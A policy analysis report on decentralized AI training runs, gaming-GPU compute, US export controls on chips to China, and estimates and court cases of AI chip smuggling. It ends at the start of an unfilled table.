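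### Covenant-72B

Covenant AI trained its model on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people in its own cryptocurrency for contributing to AI projects. Anyone with suitable hardware could join without approval, so strangers could send useless or harmful updates. To guard against this, a program called a validator scored the updates. It measured the model's loss on a small sample of text before and after applying a participant's update. It also compared the improvement on text assigned to that participant with that on other text. A participant whose update helped more with the other text had probably copied someone else's work, and got a negative score.

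At least 70 peers took part at some point. In an average round, 24.4 peers sent updates and the validator accepted 16.9, so about three in ten updates went unused. Some of the surplus was deliberate, because Covenant AI wanted spare peers ready to replace any that dropped out. Estimates based on connection speed leave out this unused work.

These peers were small servers. Covenant AI expected each to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data center GPUs, and a set of eight rents for about $50 an hour. At eight GPUs each, the average of 16.9 peers comes to about 135 chips, or about 300 H100-equivalents. The run is good evidence that more than a hundred data center chips can work together over ordinary connections, but it didn't test whether gaming PCs can.

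Lidin and colleagues report "compute utilization" of 94.5 percent, because peers computed for 20 minutes in each round and spent only 70 seconds communicating. That is the share of time the chips were busy. Their share of peak speed was much lower. Each peer processed 192 passages of 2,048 tokens per step, with 30 steps per round, so a round covered:

**16.9 × 192 × 2,048 × 30 ≈ 199 million tokens**

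The network delivered about 6.8e16 FLOP/s, based on 6 × 72 billion operations per token and 21 minutes per round. That is around 22 percent of the chips' peak, compared with the 38 to 43 percent Meta reported for Llama 3.1. Most of the shortfall must have come from within the peers, because they spent so little time waiting for the internet. At that pace, the full run would have taken about 80 days.

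Covenant-72B scored 67.1 on MMLU. LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens with about 1.8 times as much compute, scored 65.6, and K2 Diamond, an open 65-billion-parameter model trained in a data center, scored 65.5. But LLaMA-2-70B beat Covenant-72B on five of the seven tests, by as much as 5.4 points.

As Lidin and colleagues acknowledge, these comparisons aren't controlled, because the models learned from different data. Covenant AI used a filtered collection of web text that came out a year after LLaMA-2-70B. It ended the training with 14 billion tokens of better material, more than a quarter of which was examples of instructions and answers, and this improved the model's scores on harder tests. The lead on MMLU may therefore come more from the data than from the training network.

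A more revealing comparison is with what a data center could have done in 2026. If better methods cut the compute needed threefold a year, matching LLaMA-2-70B should by then have taken about 5 percent of its original compute. At the slower rate of 1.57-fold a year, it should have taken 30 percent. Covenant AI used 57 percent, or two to eleven times the expected amount. Small experiments suggest that training across about 20 peers adds a penalty of only 20 to 50 percent, so much of the difference probably comes from the small company's training recipe.

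Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, similarly wrote in his newsletter that people would have been pleased with such a model in 2023 or 2024, but that it might seem old-fashioned now (Clark 2026, *ImportAI 449*).

### Splitting a model among smaller machines

Every Covenant peer had to hold the whole model. Pluralis Research instead divides its models into stages, so that a machine with one GPU can hold a single stage.

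Pluralis' first public run produced a 7.5-billion-parameter model on more than 1,700 consumer GPUs. The machines often failed to exchange their results properly. Snewin reports in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* that some averaged their results with only a tenth of their peers. Pluralis let training continue and corrected the resulting drift by occasionally averaging a small part of the parameters.

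The next run, Pluralis-8B, made that kind of averaging the main method and did it in the background. (Pluralis had also trained a separate 8-billion-parameter "Protocol Model" in 2025.) *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a 40-day run in which machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. The model's loss stayed close to that of a reference run in a data center. Relative to peak speed, the pooled hardware processed 63 percent as many tokens as H100s in one place. By the usual formula, its utilization was about 22 percent, the same as Covenant-72B's.

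The total amount of computation was small, equal to what 19 H100s would do in 40 days at 40 percent utilization. That is slightly more than the 16 H100s that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unmonitored. Pluralis required each machine to have a connection speed of at least 200 megabits a second. It also ran a central service that checked each machine's hardware and software, assigned it a stage and issued the credentials it needed to communicate with other machines.

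In June 2025, a third company, Macrocosmos, invited anyone to help train a 15-billion-parameter model. Cruz writes in *Orion-100B* that the system failed almost immediately because of overload and deliberate attacks. Macrocosmos went back to a model a tenth of the size and ran more than 700 experiments before scaling up again.

Orion-100B, the result of that work, has more parameters than Covenant-72B but was only a test of the system. Macrocosmos rented 48 A100s in five American data centers, so it didn't have to deal with participants it didn't know. The company stopped the run after two days to save money, having trained on a thousandth as many tokens as Covenant AI. At the run's speed of about 9,000 tokens a second, training on a typical 20 tokens per parameter would have taken seven years.

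The test is still useful because it combined older chips with internet connections. The A100s trained at about 65 percent of the speed they would reach side by side. They also paused for 22 minutes to synchronize after every 100 minutes of training, which lowered their overall speed to roughly half the side-by-side speed. This agrees with Long's estimate of a twofold slowdown, though his was for a much smaller model. The connections were fast, with a median upload speed of 856 megabits a second.

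Cruz argues that this approach is cheaper to join, since the 16 A100s that hold one copy of the model rent for $20 an hour, while a Covenant peer's eight B200s rent for $50. But the B200s have 3.6 times the peak speed for 2.5 times the price, so at the same utilization the A100s cost about 44 percent more per operation.

### Reinforcement learning over slow links

Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2, from 2025, was the largest decentralized reinforcement learning run that Epoch AI had found by the end of that year. More than 800 machines took part. The run further trained QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model from Alibaba that already had most of the final model's abilities.

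Reinforcement learning suits slow connections because most of the machines only have to run the model. Each one attempts problems and sends back its attempts as plain text, each well under a megabyte. A smaller set of training machines scores every attempt against others at the same problem, then adjusts the model's parameters to make the better attempts more likely.

The machines making attempts have to download the new parameters. For a 32-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter, that is 64 gigabytes, which takes 17 minutes at 500 megabits a second. The machines can keep working in the meantime, because training still works when their attempts come from a version of the model that is a few updates old, often two to five. In pre-training, by contrast, every copy of the model produces its own updates, and the peers have to combine them.

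Generating attempts also takes more chip time than learning from them, because chips spend much of the generation time fetching parameters from memory. Prime Intellect's method required even more generation. If every attempt at a problem succeeded, or every one failed, there was no better attempt to learn from, so Prime Intellect discarded that group and generated more. The scattered machines ended up doing four times as much computing as the training machines.

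For someone seeking a dangerous model, scattered hardware is more promising for improving an existing model than for training one from scratch. They could download a strong open-weight model and train it on a particular skill, using many machines to run copies that practice it. The obstacle is again memory, since a single copy of Kimi K3 needs 18 H100s. A group can split a copy among several machines, as Prime Intellect did in a project to generate training data, but then the slow links between them delay every token.

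### Several sites under one owner

Large companies spread training over several sites for a different reason: clusters of more than 100,000 AI chips are outgrowing single data centers, according to *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026). The article also reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks to join sites in different regions. In the test described earlier, Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model at eight sites about as fast as at one.

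Such a company owns all the hardware, can reserve private fiber and doesn't have to check for cheating. Its results show how far the methods can go under good conditions, so they don't carry over to volunteers. Volunteers can still use many of the methods, because Google publishes them. Epoch AI notes that Google and Meta study these methods partly because they make it easier to reuse older hardware and keep training when chips fail.

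### Has the twentyfold growth continued?

In December 2025, Epoch AI calculated that the largest decentralized runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year. They were still some 1,000 times smaller than the largest frontier runs, which were growing about fivefold a year. If both trends held, the gap would shrink fourfold a year and close after:

**log 1,000 / log (20 / 5) ≈ 5 years**

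Epoch AI's own answer was five and a half years.

That growth is so large largely because it started from a tiny base. A 600,000-fold increase to 6e23 FLOP, the top of Epoch AI's range for the largest runs, implies that it started at about 1e18 FLOP, which one H100 could perform in under an hour.

Growth since then has been much slower. Covenant-72B used about eight times the compute of INTELLECT-1, which Prime Intellect finished about 15 months earlier. That is roughly fivefold growth a year, no faster than the frontier. At 20-fold a year, a run in March 2026 would have used about 2.5e24 FLOP. Covenant-72B used only 1.6 times the compute of Consilience 40B. The top of Epoch AI's range for earlier decentralized runs is higher than Covenant-72B's total, although Lidin and colleagues call Covenant-72B the largest such run by compute.

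The two documented runs from later in 2026 are both smaller than Covenant-72B. A bigger one could be under way or have gone largely unnoticed, and a handful of runs is too few to establish a trend. But if the 20-fold growth rate had held, the largest run by December would have used around 2.4e25 FLOP, about 50 times as much as Covenant-72B.

Covenant AI's network may also have been further behind frontier data centers than Epoch AI estimated. Epoch put the network's speed at 9e17 FLOP/s, about 300 times slower than a frontier data center. The settings that Lidin and colleagues report imply 6.8e16 FLOP/s, more than 4,000 times slower. Even at full speed, 160 B200s doing 16-bit arithmetic reach only 3.6e17 FLOP/s, less than half of Epoch's estimate.

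For policy, how far decentralized training runs are from fixed amounts of compute matters as much as how far they are from the frontier. The table shows how long decentralized runs would take to grow from the size of Covenant-72B to those amounts.

| Training compute | Multiple of Covenant-72B | Time at fivefold a year | Time at 20-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e24 FLOP, banned by the draft treaty | 2 | 6 months | 3 months |
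| 1e25 FLOP, the EU's threshold | 21 | 1.9 years | 1 year |
| 1e26 FLOP, California's threshold | 210 | 3.3 years | 1.8 years |
| 5e26 FLOP, about the size of Grok 4 | 1,050 | 4.3 years | 2.3 years |

Better training methods would shorten these times for anyone aiming at a particular ability. Suppose the ability takes 1e25 FLOP to train today, this requirement falls threefold a year, and the compute used in decentralized runs grows fivefold a year. Decentralized runs would then be large enough in a little over a year. If training over the internet wasted nine-tenths of the compute, it would take about ten months longer.

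### What could end the growth

Those times assume that someone keeps paying for larger runs. An average of 16.9 peers contributed to each round of Covenant-72B's training. At $50 an hour each, they would have cost about $1.6 million over 80 days, or about twice as much per operation as DeepSeek said it spent on training V3. At the same cost per operation, a run of 1e25 FLOP would cost around $35 million, and one of 1e26 FLOP around $350 million. These estimates exclude peers whose updates went unused.

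Covenant AI's contributors earned cryptocurrency, so the budget depended on the currency's price. Soon after the run, the company left Bittensor. Its founder, Sam Dare, called the network's claim that no single entity controlled it "a lie", according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'*, and the price of Bittensor's currency fell 15 percent. A network funded this way can lose its developers and much of its budget at the same time.

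Training over the internet can also run short of participants. Partway through training Covenant-72B, the company had to extend its schedule because fewer peers were contributing than planned.

In April 2026, BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) described plans to train a far larger model on the same part of Bittensor that Covenant AI had used. A model like Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them on each token, would take about six times the compute of Covenant-72B, or nearly 17 months on the same network. If every peer had to hold the whole model, each would need about 6 terabytes of memory, four times what eight B200s have. Splitting the model among peers would avoid this, but no one has yet done that for a full training run near this size.

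In principle, the world has plenty of chips for larger decentralized training runs. Epoch AI counted the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s at the end of 2025 and assumed many of them sit idle for long periods. Folding@home, the volunteer project that simulated proteins, reached 2.4e18 FLOP/s at its peak, about 36 times the speed of the Covenant-72B run. A training network that fast could do 2e25 FLOP in 100 days. Epoch AI used such comparisons to estimate that decentralized networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold, enough for three to six more years of growth at the previous rate.

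But owners of idle data center chips can usually rent them out for cash. Even Prime Intellect, after two decentralized runs, trained its larger next model, INTELLECT-3, centrally.

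## What gaming graphics cards could contribute

Covenant-72B was trained on small servers full of data center GPUs. Far more people own gaming cards, but each card is slower, has less memory and lacks a fast link to other cards. About 10,000 of Nvidia's best gaming cards in one warehouse could complete a training run of 1e25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, in six months. Matching that with cards in people's homes might take more than 200,000.

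### Speed, power and price

The gaming card figures below come from NVIDIA's specifications. The link speeds count traffic in both directions.

| | RTX 4090 | RTX 5090 | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed in training (trillion FLOP/s) | 165 | 210 | 989 |
| Memory | 24 GB | 32 GB | 80 GB |
| Memory speed (GB per second) | 1,008 | 1,792 | 3,350 |
| Link to other chips in the same machine (GB per second) | 64 | 128 | 900 |
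| Maximum power | 450 W | 575 W | 700 W |
| Price | $1,599 at launch | $1,999 at launch; from $6,599 in November 2026 | About $26,000 in 2025 |

An H100 is 4.7 times as fast as an RTX 5090, although TSMC makes both on the same class of process node. Part of the gap comes from the way Nvidia configures its gaming cards. When a chip multiplies blocks of numbers, it keeps a running total of the products in either 16 bits, which lets rounding errors build up, or 32 bits, which is the usual choice for training. The H100 runs at full speed either way, but the RTX 5090 drops from 419 trillion operations a second with 16-bit totals to 210 trillion with 32-bit totals.

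This makes gaming cards an inefficient use of electricity. Per watt, the H100 does nearly four times as much training arithmetic as the RTX 5090, and even the V100, released in 2017, does slightly more than the RTX 5090.

A low price used to make up for this. The RTX 5090 launched in January 2025 at $1,999 (The FPS Review's *NVIDIA Delivers 57-Page Whitepaper on RTX “Blackwell” GPUs*), which gave it 2.8 times as much training speed per dollar as an H100. But in September 2026, the card disappeared from online shops in the US, and resellers asked as much as $9,500 (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's RTX 5090 vanishes from online retail in the US*). By mid-November it was back in stock, with prices starting at $6,599 (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models*). At that price, it gives about 16 percent less training speed per dollar than an H100 did in 2025, not counting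 the cost of the PC it runs in.

Prices for cheaper cards have risen too. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) tracked the lowest price in ten countries and found a 35 percent rise in three months. In the US, the entry-level RTX 5050 went from $310 to $420 in one month.

### Why memory runs out first

Running a model takes about two bytes per parameter, or less with rounding. Training takes much more. In the usual setup, the chip keeps a 16-bit parameter and a 16-bit correction to it for the fast arithmetic, plus 32-bit versions of the parameter and of AdamW's two running averages:

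**2 + 2 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 16 bytes per parameter**

A 24 GB card can therefore train a model of at most 1.5 billion parameters by itself. A model with 70 billion parameters needs 1,120 GB, which is 47 of these cards, 35 RTX 5090s or 14 H100s. These counts leave no memory for processing text. Developers can reduce the requirement to eight bytes per parameter by storing one copy of everything in 16 bits. That lowers the number of 24 GB cards from 47 to 24 but increases the risk of rounding errors.

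Enough RTX 5090s to match the speed of 2,200 H100s would have nearly twice as much total memory, but each card holds so little that the model has to be split into many pieces that constantly exchange results. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers. Long pointed out that one layer takes up only about 2 GB, but in training it takes about 14 GB. A 24 GB card can hold only one layer at that size, so in practice each copy of the model would occupy about 80 cards.

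Mixture-of-experts models make the memory problem worse, because even the parameters that a token doesn't use have to be in memory. Kimi K2 uses 32 billion parameters at a time. Holding an ordinary model of that size in memory during training would take 22 gaming cards, but holding all of K2's roughly one trillion parameters would take 667. Researchers have tried putting different experts on different machines. Epoch AI lists two such systems, learning@home and SPES, but nobody has used either to train a model close to K2's size.

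*Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) proposes a more radical solution, which is to divide the model into blocks that can learn separately. Ordinarily, a layer can't learn until corrections have come back through every later layer. In BlockTrain, each block receives the correct answer mixed with random noise and learns to recover the answer, with a different range of noise for each block. To produce text, the finished model starts from noise and cleans it up one block at a time. A machine needs to store and train only its own block, which took a few gigabytes in the experiments.

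On a small text-prediction task, BlockTrain reached a loss of 1.36, compared with about 1.32 for ordinary training. The models were tiny, though, and the larger tests ran on A100 data-center chips. In simulations of slow connections, the loss barely changed when 86 percent of updates arrived before the deadline, but waiting for that many took nearly five times as long as the ideal case. Results got much worse when fewer than about 60 percent arrived in time. There is no evidence so far that the method works for models a thousand times larger. If it does, memory will stop being the main obstacle.

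Changing an existing model is much easier than training a new one. *You can now train a 70b language model at home* (Willison, 2024) reported that the company Answer.AI had released software in March 2024 that could fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter model on two gaming cards. The software uses QLoRA, which stores the original parameters in four bits each, leaves them unchanged and trains a small set of new ones. The model then takes up 35 gigabytes instead of 1,120. A hobbyist with gaming cards can therefore already train a mid-sized open-weight model further. The strongest open models are still too big. At four bits per parameter, Kimi K3 would fill the memory of 44 RTX 5090s, before counting the memory needed for training.

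### Ten thousand cards in a warehouse

A developer with enough money could buy gaming cards and put them all in one building, where fast local networks would avoid the losses of training over the internet. For 1e25 FLOP in 180 days at 30 percent utilization, the number of RTX 5090s is:

**1e25 / (2.095e14 × 0.30 × 1.56e7) ≈ 10,200 cards**

The cards would draw 5.9 megawatts, compared with 1.5 for the 2,200 H100s that could do the same run. Electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour would cost about $2 million. The cards would have cost $20 million at the launch price, a little over a third of what the H100s would cost. At November's price they would cost $67 million, $11 million more than the H100s, so anyone who can legally buy data center GPUs has little reason to build such a warehouse.

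The assumed 30 percent is generous for gaming cards, because the model needs so many cards and the links between them are slow. At 15 percent, the developer would need twice as many. Their bulky coolers also don't fit standard servers, and Nvidia's license for its gaming drivers forbids data center use. Neither problem would stop a developer in a country where Nvidia can't enforce the license.

### A forecast from 2024

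The most thorough study of this possibility is *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* (2024), by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. It simulates how many high-end gaming cards Chinese buyers could stockpile by 2035.

In the baseline scenario, buyers import cards legally and keep the volume low enough to avoid provoking stricter rules. IAPS considered this likely if the controls on Chinese chipmaking mostly worked and the policy on gaming cards didn't change. In the "massive investment" scenario, China spends heavily and keeps broad access to the market. IAPS thought this implausible, since the US government would react, and used it as an upper bound. In the "improved enforcement" scenario, legal supply shrinks and buyers have to smuggle some of the cards.

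IAPS concluded that a well-funded effort could collect hundreds of thousands or even millions of cards over ten years. Better policy and enforcement could cut that number to about a third. A gaming card cost less than a tenth as much as a data center GPU and had three to six times the theoretical performance per dollar. IAPS expected a data center GPU to train large models about three times as fast as a gaming card in 2025 and five times as fast in 2035.

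A stockpile of that size could quickly replicate GPT-4. At 30 percent utilization, 300,000 RTX 5090s would take about 13 days to perform the estimated 2.1e25 FLOP of GPT-4's training. Within five years, the stockpile could train a model with the amount of compute IAPS expected OpenAI to use for GPT-5, but it would not keep up with the frontier.

The study also predicted that China's interest in gaming cards would depend on how many AI chips its own factories could make. If they could make enough, nobody would want gaming cards for long, because the two would be about equally fast. IAPS estimated that the stockpile of gaming cards would have at most a fifth of the total computing power of Chinese-made chips.

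### What has happened since

When IAPS wrote, high-end gaming cards needed a license for export to China but qualified for an exception, because Nvidia didn't design or market them for data centers. On performance alone, they would have been restricted, since an RTX 4090 has a TPP of about 5,300 and an RTX 5090 about 6,700, both over the limit of 4,800. IAPS advised the US to keep the distinction between gaming and data center cards for now, but to refuse the exception for any gaming card well suited to large AI workloads.

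US policy has since moved that way. The government limited sales of the RTX 5090 to China, and Nvidia released a cut-down version, according to *China Fails To Stop Tech Firms From Using NVIDIA Chips* (2026). That version, the RTX 5090 D v2, has 24 gigabytes of memory instead of 32, so each copy of a large AI model needs more cards. After reports that Beijing had banned it, the Chinese card maker Colorful denied there had ever been a ban and launched a new model of the card in June (Mujtaba, *Colorful Says China Never Actually Banned the RTX 5090 D v2*, 2026).

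The US retailer Micro Center has started asking people who buy an RTX 5090 for identification and a promise not to export the card. These checks follow federal guidance on diverted goods, although federal law doesn't seem to require them, according to TweakTown's *Micro Center starts asking RTX 5090 buyers for ID* (2026).

Chinese workshops also fit gaming cards with more memory or reshape them for servers, according to news reports cited by IAPS. For *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), GamersNexus reporters visited repair shops that salvage parts from dead boards of banned GPUs and modify them by hand. Adding memory addresses gaming cards' main weakness, their limited memory. With 48 gigabytes per card, a 70-billion-parameter model would need 24 cards instead of 47. The added memory doesn't improve the cards' speed or the links between them.

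Demand has changed the most. Chinese technology companies bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation cards in a year to make up for a shortage of AI chips, according to Financial Times reporting cited in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia GPUs in a single year*. China's own AI chip production doubled in 2026 but still fell short of what its largest technology companies wanted. IAPS had expected purchases of millions of cards over a decade, so the current pace exceeds most of the range it considered plausible.

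A card at the TPP limit of 4,800 does at most 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Gaming cards are restricted to half that speed in training, but workstation cards aren't. A million cards at this limit would provide roughly 150,000 H100-equivalents if they were all gaming cards, and 300,000 if they were all workstation cards. That is 17 to 34 percent of what Epoch expects Huawei to produce in 2026, which is roughly consistent with IAPS's estimate of a fifth.

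Even at the lower figure, a million cards in one place could do 7e26 FLOP in 180 days at 30 percent utilization, more than xAI used for Grok 4. But the cards are spread across many firms, which probably use a large share of them to run models for customers. A firm with a tenth of the cards could do 7e25 FLOP if it could keep all 100,000 working together. That is three times the estimated training compute for GPT-4, so the prediction that gaming cards could replicate GPT-4 seems conservative.

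IAPS was too optimistic about the speed of gaming cards relative to data-center chips. Its threefold gap is right for the H100 over the RTX 4090 if the 4090 keeps its totals in 16 bits. By the same measure, Nvidia's B200 is already 5.4 times as fast as an RTX 5090, a gap IAPS didn't expect until 2035. With 32-bit totals, the B200 is nearly 11 times as fast. Gaming cards have also lost their price advantage, at least for American buyers.

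Supply may also be tightening. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) said in November that the cards China can buy legally were running short. If Chinese firms keep buying these cards, it will be because they can't get enough better hardware.

### Cards left in people's homes

Volunteers have already paid for their cards, so today's prices matter less to them. They lose on almost everything else. Suppose they own RTX 4090s and leave them on for half of each day. Utilization is 20 percent, slightly below the 22 percent of Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B. Combining the work of so many peers over slow connections takes six times as much compute, which is a placeholder for a loss nobody has measured at this scale. To match a data center run of 1e25 FLOP in 180 days, they would need:

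**6 × 1e25 / (1.65e14 × 0.20 × 0.5 × 1.56e7) ≈ 234,000 cards**

If the loss were only twofold, 78,000 cards would be enough. Pluralis's first public run, the largest documented one on gaming cards, had a little over 1,700. With a sixfold loss, the volunteers would perform 6e25 FLOP, so a law that counts operations would cover their model well before it became as capable as a data center model trained with the same number of operations.

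Each owner's card would use about 970 kilowatt-hours, which costs around $146 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $34 million across all owners. Renting enough B200s to do the original run would cost about $26 million at the price Covenant's peers would have paid for their servers. So a project that had to pay gamers just for their electricity would save money by renting data center chips. Home cards make sense only if their owners are willing to pay for the electricity themselves, or if the project can't rent better chips.

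### How many cards are out there?

Manufacturers ship tens of millions of graphics cards a year, but most have 16 gigabytes of memory or less. The number with at least 24 gigabytes is uncertain. If five million such cards are in use, each as fast as an RTX 4090, they add up to about 835,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 5 percent of the AI chips that Epoch counted worldwide at the end of 2025, and close to one year of Huawei's output.

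The 234,000 cards in the example would then be about one in 21 suitable cards. If only one million exist, the project would have to recruit nearly a quarter of their owners. Cards with less memory could join by holding part of a layer, but each would add more network traffic.

### Folding@home and Bitcoin

Folding@home shows how much computing power volunteers can provide in the best case. In the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic, so many people joined to help find treatments that the project reached 2.4e18 FLOP/s, which Epoch notes was more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined at the time. This surge depended on a global emergency and didn't last.

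A network of RTX 4090s would need about 73,500 cards online at once to deliver that speed at 20 percent utilization. After a sixfold loss in efficiency, 100 days at that speed would match a data center run of about 3.5e24 FLOP, close to what Moonshot used for Kimi K2. The resulting model would be useful, but well behind the open-weight models anyone could already download.

Protein simulation was also easier to divide among computers. Folding@home gave each computer a piece of work small enough for an ordinary PC, and the computers didn't need to exchange anything with one another. If one dropped out, the project sent its piece to another. But in a training run split by layers, a missing machine stalls its whole chain until another takes over.

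Epoch valued Bitcoin's mining machines and sites at $30 billion. It started from a mining company's estimate that each exahash per second of capacity (a quintillion guesses a second) costs $30 million to install, including the site. The whole network ran at about 943 exahashes per second. Epoch calculated that a $30 billion data center could do a training run of 3e27 FLOP.

At November's prices, $30 billion would buy about 4.5 million RTX 5090s, more than Nvidia could easily supply. If the cards ran all day for 180 days, still with 20 percent utilization and a sixfold loss, they could match a data center training run of about 5e26 FLOP, the size of Grok 4's. That is a sixth of what Epoch's single site could do.

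The comparison is weak evidence about home computers, however, because Bitcoin miners are mostly businesses that run specialized machines in large sites with cheap power. Mining is also easier to distribute than AI training, since anyone can check a miner's work almost instantly and miners hardly need to communicate. A similar network for AI would probably use warehouses of data center GPUs, which do more work per dollar and per watt than gaming cards. A government could find the companies that owned them much more easily than it could find 234,000 gamers, because the companies would have buildings and large power bills.

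### What volunteers are training now

CrowdGPT, a community project that appeared in 2026, wants people to contribute their own computers to train a shared model. CrowdGPT's *Crowd-v1* describes its first model, which has about 658 million parameters. The developers have so far released it untrained, with random parameters, so it can't yet produce sensible text. Each participant downloads the whole model, which at 16 bytes per parameter needs 10.5 gigabytes of memory, an amount many gaming cards have. The model's parameter count is also close to the 600 million that Epoch gave as the most a home connection could exchange in ten minutes without compression.

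At 20 tokens per parameter, training Crowd-v1 would take about 5e19 FLOP. A single RTX 4090 could do that in 12 days at 30 percent utilization. The project tests whether strangers will cooperate, and the EU's compute threshold is 200,000 times higher than what its model would use.

A Microsoft patent proposes training AI on gaming PCs when their owners aren't using them, possibly in return for rewards, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Patent Proposes Paying Gamers to Let AI Train* (2026). The article raises concerns about privacy, security and wear on the hardware. Microsoft could reach far more PCs than a startup could, but one large American company would then be in charge of the run, so a regulator would know whom to contact. Several startups already want to rent idle gaming PCs for running models, which avoids most of the memory and communication problems of training. Tom's Hardware's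 *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks* describes their profitability as unproven.

### Signs that volunteers can supply more

A convincing demonstration would have to both solve the memory problem and attract enough people. One good milestone would be training a 70-billion-parameter model for 30 days on 10,000 gaming cards in people's homes. No export license controls these cards once people own them. With one layer per card, the cards would hold about 125 copies of the model. At 20 percent utilization, they would perform 8.6e23 FLOP, nearly twice as much as Covenant-72B took.

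The total would matter less than how it was reached, so the organizers should publish how many cards were online each hour, how many people stayed after the first week, and what they were paid. If the number of cards stayed steady after rewards fell, the supply would look much more durable than Bittensor's. The organizers should also train the same model in a data center, as Pluralis did, to measure how much work the network wastes, because a network that wastes five-sixths of its work needs six times as many volunteers.

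BlockTrain or a similar method could make more gaming cards usable sooner. If someone used it to train a model with several billion parameters on 8 GB or 12 GB cards, with only a few percent loss in performance, the usable hardware would grow from the few million best cards to most of the world's gaming PCs.

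## How many controlled chips get through

Chinese companies have bought gaming cards in large numbers because they can't get enough data center GPUs. They still get some controlled chips from smugglers and rent others in foreign data centers, which was mostly legal until November 2026. One estimate is that smugglers brought around 140,000 chips into China in 2024, enough for a training run larger than xAI's for Grok 4, but the true number could be less than a tenth of that.

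### An estimate built on sellers

Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand controlled chips were smuggled, with a median of about 140,000. Their paper, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, was written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They used a Monte Carlo simulation, which picks a random value for each unknown quantity from a plausible range, combines the values, and repeats this many times to get a spread of results.

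In most runs of the model, all the chips come from small sellers:

**chips per year = sellers × chips per seller per month × 12**

Grunewald and Fist assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each moving 17 to 1,000 chips a month. For ranges this wide, a sensible midpoint is the square root of the two ends multiplied together. That gives about 75 sellers and 130 chips a month:

**75 × 130 × 12 = 117,000**

The model also includes a second route, in which cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia pass on part of much larger orders. The midpoints for this route come to about 63,000 chips, but Grunewald and Fist gave only a 20 percent chance that it was in use alongside the first. They gave another 5 percent chance that the whole framework was wrong.

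The result depends heavily on how many chips a typical seller sells. Grunewald and Fist collected news reports in which sellers averaged about 200 chips a year, or 17 a month, and used that average as the bottom of their range. At that rate, 75 sellers would sell about 15,000 chips a year. The top of the range is much higher because reporters also found single orders of more than 2,000. Grunewald and Fist acknowledge that they modeled how smuggling could succeed rather than how it could fail, so they probably understate its difficulty.

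They also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese websites, though some were probably fake. The stock figures that sellers gave implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. This is close to the median estimate but doesn't independently support it, because the same search helped them set the number of sellers.

If the estimate is right, smuggled chips made up 1 to 40 percent of the training compute that China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10 percent. That total includes Huawei's chips and the H20s that Nvidia sold legally.

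At 30 percent utilization, 140,000 H100s could do about 6.5e26 FLOP in 180 days. Even 10,000 could do 4.6e25, more than Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. But the smuggled chips went to many buyers, so no single developer is likely to have had close to all of them.

### Charges and convictions

The largest case concerns servers from an American manufacturer, widely believed to be Super Micro Computer. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged a Super Micro co-founder and two other people linked to the company over an alleged plot to send about $2.5 billion of AI servers to China illegally. One of them, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts on October 8 (China Economic Review, *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China*, 2026). The co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending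 AI servers to China*, 2026).

On December 8, prosecutors added a fourth defendant, Shuwei Shao. The US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that the conspirators diverted servers partly on behalf of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, and its customers. US and Singaporean authorities are investigating Megaspeed over possible chip smuggling, according to Reuters' *US charges person working on behalf of Megaspeed with diverting Nvidia technology* (2026).

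On August 24, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, charged nine people with illegally selling servers to Chinese customers. The case involves 130 servers with Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip, and the indictment alleges that 74 of them entered China, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). The prosecutors call a senior Nvidia manager the "central figure", and China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) describes this as the first known indictment of an Nvidia worker over alleged illegal exports.

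On October 1, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a California computer company. The U.S. Department of Justice accuses him of sending controlled servers to China through third countries (*California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). Prosecutors say his company received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024 (IANS, *US man charged in $300 million China tech case*, 2026). Lui faces three counts, and no court has ruled on the allegations.

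Federal prosecutors have also brought cases in Tampa and Houston. EconoTimes counted 14 defendants in five US cases by December 1. Some defendants had pleaded guilty and courts had entered some judgments, but one court had excluded key evidence. The equipment in the US cases allegedly passed through intermediaries in third countries.

Prosecutors usually give values in dollars, so the number of chips has to be estimated from prices. One order in the Lui indictment was for 27 servers at about $7.6 million. If each server held eight chips, as such servers typically do, the price was about $35,000 per chip. Grunewald and Fist describe another order of 2,400 H100s in servers for $120 million, or $50,000 per chip. The table uses these two prices.

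| Case | Charges | Equipment alleged | Approximate chips | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
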